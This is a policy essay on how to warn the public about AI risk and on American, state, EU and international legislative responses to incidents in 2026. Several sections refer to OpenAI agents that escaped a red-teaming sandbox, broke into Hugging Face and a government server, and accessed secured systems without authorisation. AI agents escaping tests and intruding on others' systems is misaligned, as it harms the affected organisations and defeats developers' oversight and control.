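Campaigners disagree about whether to warn people of extinction or of more familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for warning about the familiar harms. They write that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can easily imagine losing a child who has become attached to a chatbot, but not a takeover by superintelligent machines. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that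 they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

In an October 2025 test, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four short messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal.

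This method stops people from calling everything important, but it only ranks the messages and doesn't measure how many people each one would influence. It also relies on people to predict their own behaviour, which the signatures on Change.org suggest they do badly.

A message can also rank first because people already agree with it. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Their pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, so a campaign about jobs may change fewer people's views than the message's popularity suggests.

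The focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues also weaken the case for talking about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely saw the threat to their jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred feared this reaction when they proposed building a movement on unemployment. Earlier research that Battiston and colleagues cite found that promises to protect workers are less effective when the threat is automation than when it is immigration or offshoring.

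Warnings about extinction don't seem to reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about either extinction, present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale to rate AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, extinction headlines raised the rating by about a quarter of a point. In one experiment they seemed to reduce the rated impact of present harms by 0.4 points out of ten, but a larger experiment found no such effect. Participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

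So extinction headlines can change beliefs even though people rank extinction last. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislature has limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts regulators and research funding. Hoes and Gilardi also measured petition-signing and support for AI policies, but their main article doesn't report the effects on either.

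The summer 2026 message tests suggest that campaigners can use both kinds of warning. Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, children and privacy, moves to the Hugging Face breach and only then raises catastrophe. This fits the reasoning of Trippenbach and colleagues better than their conclusion. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was influential because people already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If extinction warnings fail because people have nothing to compare the danger with, a real incident might give them something. No incident like the Hugging Face breach had happened when they wrote in 2025.

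Making a danger feel personal changes people's policy views more on some issues than on others. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. The paper reports two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). The personal story made the issue feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Its effect on policy views was only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding but 0.54 for satellites. Effects of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th on science funding and about the 71st on satellites.

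The two experiments used different questions, which may explain some of that gap. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but the satellite attack, like the hospital attack, would disrupt services that people rarely think about. In both experiments, people who knew less about the issue generally changed their views more, so an unfamiliar AI incident could have a large effect on those who hear about it.

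Present harms are probably the better way to get people's attention. But the attention may lead only to rules about those harms, as it did after the deaths linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at measures such as age restrictions. They hope safety tests, audits and liability rules brought in to protect children would later cover catastrophic risks as well. Even these broader rules would regulate how companies build more capable models, but would not necessarily stop them from doing so.

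### An experiment that varies the disaster

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the type of AI disaster and then measured which policies people wanted. The closest study is *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers in Cologne and at Harvard registered for May 2026 with about 1,500 American adults. It varies whether AI makes decisions in areas such as weapons or the courts, and under what form of governance. The study covers uses of AI rather than accidents, and its registration contains no results.

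A better experiment would give each person one realistic news report and vary three parts of it independently.

| Part of the report | Versions |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Hospital computers fail; the power grid fails; an engineered virus spreads |
| Deaths | None; 50; 5,000 |
| Cause | Criminals used AI; an AI agent acted without permission; officials disagree about AI's part; AI played no part |

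This makes 36 reports, though researchers might have to drop a few that nobody would believe. The reports in which AI played no part are essential because a disaster may make people want stricter rules of every kind, and only a comparison with the same disaster without AI can show how much blaming AI adds to that effect. The reports in which officials disagree about the cause would show how much support is lost when the disaster can't be clearly attributed to AI.

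Afterwards, people would choose between doing nothing, banning the harmful use, requiring a licence to train more capable models and halting their development. They should see all four options together because support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses an existing scale of support for banning advanced AI, but one of its three questions is about AI-enhanced humans and another is about sentience. A legislator deciding how to vote on a licensing bill would learn more from a question about licences.

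The experiment would be feasible. If about half of the people choose a licence or a halt, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each cause, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two causes. That is fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. Testing whether the cause matters more for one type of harm than another would take more people, about 38,000 to detect a five-point difference in the cause's effect or about 9,400 to detect a ten-point one.

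Researchers should also offer participants a chance to do something that takes a little effort or money, such as writing to a representative or giving up part of their payment. Before showing anyone a report, they should ask participants what they consider the country's most important problem. They should survey everyone again after two months to see whether participants have changed how important they consider AI, as well as their opinions about it.

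Such an experiment would be better for ranking disasters than for predicting the size of a backlash. Participants would know, or should learn afterwards, that the deaths were invented, and one report can't reproduce weeks of funerals, hearings and arguments on television. Researchers could better measure a real backlash by running a short daily poll with the same four options all year. If an AI disaster then happened, they could compare answers from the days before it with answers from just after, when politicians and companies hadn't yet had time to offer their own explanations.

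## What governments did after the incidents

By early December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American lawmakers had written several strong bills on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none of them. The White House had a voluntary agreement with the big developers. Governments' binding powers over AI developers came mostly from decisions made before the breach.

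Several proposals that look like responses to the breach existed before it, though the breach may have increased support for them.

### A kill switch bill that may not cover the breach

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced*, 2026). The sponsors already had a bill ready and cited the breach when they announced it. By August, Lieu was citing the continuing break-ins to argue that Congress should pass the bill before the end of the year.

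Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would make AI developers keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system if the computing power to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

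Under the House bill, incidents include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and it covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cite, because the breach began in such a test and mostly involved an unreleased research model.

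A court could decide that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, but the model would still have been unreleased. The exclusion is useful because developers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they shouldn't have to report every time they succeed. An exclusion that ended as soon as a model accessed somebody else's computers would serve the same purpose. The hospital attack described at the start might also fall outside the bill, because the AI would have done what the criminals intended.

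Even if Congress passed the bill, it would mainly govern existing systems. A developer could shut one down on the department's orders and keep training its successor.

### FRONTIER and MONITOR

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

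FRONTIER is the oldest. It comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of a draft they released in June, so the breach can't have inspired it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the draft.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a government-licensed private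 organisation.

Unlike the kill switch bill, FRONTIER counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident and makes no exception for tests. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach if the research model had used enough computing power.

Some of its other definitions are weak. A developer has dealt with a catastrophic risk acceptably if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so a company that expected its next model to cure common diseases could justify a great deal of danger. The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so an equally dangerous model trained with a tenth of the computing power could escape the rules.

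Under the FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Otherwise, the developer would still decide whether to release a model. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objected to this. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for private assessments would take years to develop.

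Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also describes new disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

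MONITOR, introduced by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed compulsory government testing before release, with daily fines for companies that refused, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported in the autumn of 2025. Unlike the training licence that the legislator wanted in the hospital example, a release licence applies after the model exists, when the company's own agents may already be using it.

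### SAFE AI and a limit on the pace of progress

The SAFE AI Act is the most direct response to the incidents among these bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and draft text about two weeks later. The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name.)

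Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed too dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Liability is the kind of penalty that, in Tan's model of the race, falls only on the careless developer.

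The draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. If CAISI chose to limit inputs, it might cap the computing power in a training run or the number of AI agents doing research. The company would know before it started whether it was complying, and an inspector could check.

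A limit on capabilities is harder to apply than a limit on inputs. For example, CAISI might allow the length of hacking task that a company's models can complete to double at most once a year, whereas AISI estimated in February that it was doubling every 4.7 months. But a company can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it, and a test can become too easy to measure the best models, as AISI's did. A limit on inputs avoids both problems, though a company could get round it by finding a more efficient training method.

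In the wording Hashim and colleagues quote, companies "specify" the bounds they must then obey. If CAISI couldn't reject a bound for being too loose, a company could promise to grow no faster than it had already planned.

CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only track how much AI research is done by AI. Rep. Whitesides's office calls that bill a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees.

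The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost as soon as SAFE AI became law, but most of the other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, CAISI could begin limiting growth in July 2028. If the hacking tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length every 4.7 months, they would be about 14 times as long by then as in January 2027 (2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14). The trend may not hold, but a limit that starts so late could miss the period its sponsors are worried about.

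The AI developer Anthropic has asked for something similar. On 30 November, its CEO, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

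In October, Politico had published a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would let the government stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the release threatened more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Amodei's outline isn't a bill, so lawmakers can't yet tell how strong a bill Anthropic would support once someone drafts the details.

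### The proposed halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could train or modify an advanced system until the department was fully staffed and its safety rules were in place. The bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

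A president who dislikes a regulatory law can often weaken it by understaffing the agency, but here that would prolong the pause, which would last until the department was fully staffed.

The Standard describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring's list of criteria includes the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the permanent ban would apply to models that companies already sell, because OpenAI's agents have already got into secured systems this way.

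Both versions of the bill are in committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate and to renew it every ten years. Her proposal is still a framework, not a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and much of it deals with the power of big technology companies.

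### What the White House asked of developers

President Trump has opposed binding limits. In mid-September he called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both men's remarks. Johnson's argument matches Tan's model, in which a country keeps building because it expects its rival to.

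At the end of September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. AP describes the accord as voluntary, with internal and external auditors assessing safety. The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

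The deadline makes the promise easier to check, since in January reporters can ask each company who its auditor is. But neither Hashim and colleagues nor AP mentions a penalty for missing it. An auditor also has little power over a company that is free to ignore the findings. What these auditors can do will depend on what the companies let them see and publish.

The administration's policy on new models is less clear. Officially, it doesn't require approval before release. In June, the administration issued an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November, also describes the federal framework for cybersecurity evaluations as voluntary.

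Yet Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing regime would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Hawley said in September that officials were doing some testing "informally". In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

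These accounts suggest that a frontier company now needs the government's consent in practice to release a model, or would be unwise to release one without it. Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. But no published rule seems to set out which models need consent, what tests they must pass or how a company could appeal. The known use of export controls also came a month before the Hugging Face breach.

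Informal control can work quickly, much as California's permits let the state stop Cruise in 22 days. But it can also end without notice. If officials approved a dangerous model because its developer was politically useful, the public might never find out.

### The election and the votes a law would need

In November, the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The new Congress starts in January, and its likely committee leaders have promised hearings on AI companies. Some are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

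Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republicans would be enough. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that 60 votes are probably possible because Hawley and several others have called for action.

Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate, and about 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks this would be hard at today's level of concern unless Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use.

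He thinks measures that both parties already like have a better chance, such as whistleblower protections, incident reporting and mandatory kill switches. Congress could also require developers to secure their models against theft before training more powerful ones. This requirement would limit development, but only until the company fixed its security, and a senator could vote for it to stop Chinese spies from stealing models without having any view on superintelligence.

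Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. In November, leaders of both parties supported using that bill to restrict exports of AI chips.

The chip bills were ready before the spy scandal, and one revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department also issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The scandal, which involved a famous executive, may therefore change federal law on AI sooner than the break-ins by AI agents do. The chip bills have an advantage over limits on frontier development because lawmakers can blame a foreign adversary and American companies would not have to slow their own research.

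### State laws and votes on data centres

States have done more than Congress, but they started earlier. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Its legislature had already passed the bill when Transformer published *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* on 29 May. That was weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted the vote.

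These laws can make it harder for developers to hide a problem, but they still let a company train a more capable model after it has published its plan, filed its reports and passed its audit.

The White House has also worked against state rules. In February, it told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and the bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters evidently didn't hold the bill strongly against him, though they may have had other reasons to choose him.

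Attitudes in Congress to state laws have changed since then. The June draft that led to FRONTIER would have overridden, for three years, state rules on developing frontier models. By December, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI all left stronger state laws in place. The incidents may have contributed to this change, but so may the election and a letter that 203 state lawmakers signed in June opposing the three-year override.

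Voters imposed some binding limits themselves. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that passed in November. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 on the ballot. The two may have counted different kinds of measure. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills and noise.

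One town's refusal will have little effect if the developer can build in the next county, so the number of measures is a poor guide to how much computing power they will prevent. A federal bill that cleared an early Senate vote by 73 to 25 in November could also make building easier. It would change the permitting rules, and it could remove people's main reason for objecting by protecting households from higher electricity costs.

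Opposition to data centres can still bring people into Congress who also want to restrict AI development. Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

### Outside the United States

The European Union has the clearest legal power to act against a frontier model. Under its AI Act of 2024, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are normally considered a systemic risk, and their developers must assess that risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Those powers took effect three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but lawmakers had set the date two years earlier.

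The Act covers models that companies offer in Europe and exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This leaves much the same gap as the kill switch bill, and the Act would probably not have covered the research model behind most of the breach. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could also keep training the next one in the United States, though losing European customers would leave it less money to do so.

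Australia responded to the OpenAI agent's intrusion on its government server with a forensic inquiry. The findings could help establish who was responsible, which would be useful to lawmakers anywhere, but the inquiry doesn't impose any rules on developers.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the same day Sanders introduced his bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the executives urged the UN to act. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. Any limit it set would therefore need the agreement of the two countries leading AI development.

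After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported in late September that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The American government also announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither arrangement limits what AI either country builds.

The channel could still matter if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government network without being told to. China might mistake that for an attack by the US government, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. Regular contact might also make each side a little more willing to believe the other would hold back. In Tan's model, that belief matters more than how bad a disaster would be. Building such trust would take years of evidence, and proposals in Congress to cut China off from advanced chips could make it harder.

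The table compares the main measures. "Force" means their legal status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Timing | What it restricts | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Drafted before the breach became public; cites it | Systems already in use | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER | Began as a June draft | Mainly secrecy about risks; development in an emergency | Bill |
| MONITOR | After the breach | Release | Bill |
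| SAFE AI | After the breach; cites such incidents | Release, internal use and the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | After the breach | Training, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Bill in committee |
| White House accord | After the breach | Nothing directly; provides for audits | Voluntary promise |
| Commerce Department's action on Anthropic | June, before the breach | Access to new models | Binding but temporary |
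| Illinois audit law | Passed by legislators before the breach | Nothing directly; requires audits | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
| Local votes on data centres | After the breach, mostly for other reasons | Where companies can build | Binding locally |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Law from 2024, enforcement from August 2026 | Models offered in Europe | Binding |

### Limits, defence or a faster race

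The case for expecting limits on the pace of AI progress is stronger than it was in July. Legislators who want such limits now have a draft bill to work from when the next serious incident happens. The draft has a Republican sponsor, and a leading developer is asking for something similar. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress, which could prevent the kind of confusion that lets attention to a warning fade.

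Other responses to alarm are easier to agree on, since nobody in Congress campaigns for weaker security on water systems. Crowell & Moring list proposals to deploy AI against hackers and to train and equip the local governments that run essential services. In early December, the NSA urged immediate upgrades to encryption after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. These precautions are reasonable and would also protect people from human criminals. But they give governments a reason to want better models, since the companies that build the most dangerous models may also make the best defensive tools.

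Secrecy is a related risk. Trahan said her bill would keep responsibility for AI safety in the open rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus". The White House instead chose the country's top intelligence official to lead its Super Intelligence Force. Intelligence agencies may be better than the Commerce Department at handling stolen models and foreign hackers. But if they classified the details of incidents, voters and most legislators would have less chance to react, and other developers might repeat the mistakes.

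Fear of China works against limits in most of these debates. It is why Johnson rejects a moratorium and why both parties support tighter chip controls, which would slow China's developers and leave American ones free to speed up. Wiblin thinks such controls would strengthen the United States in negotiations if it ever wanted a treaty. They might, but China could just as well respond by spending more on its own chips, and a government that feels safely ahead may lose interest in a treaty.

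For the next two years, President Trump's opposition is probably the largest obstacle to a limit on how fast companies can develop AI. Congress seems likely to pass rules on reporting, shutdown and exports first, unless Trump changes his mind or someone attaches the limit to a bill he needs. His administration could slow a developer sooner, since it has already blocked access to new models once without waiting for Congress, but it could also let the developer go ahead the following month.
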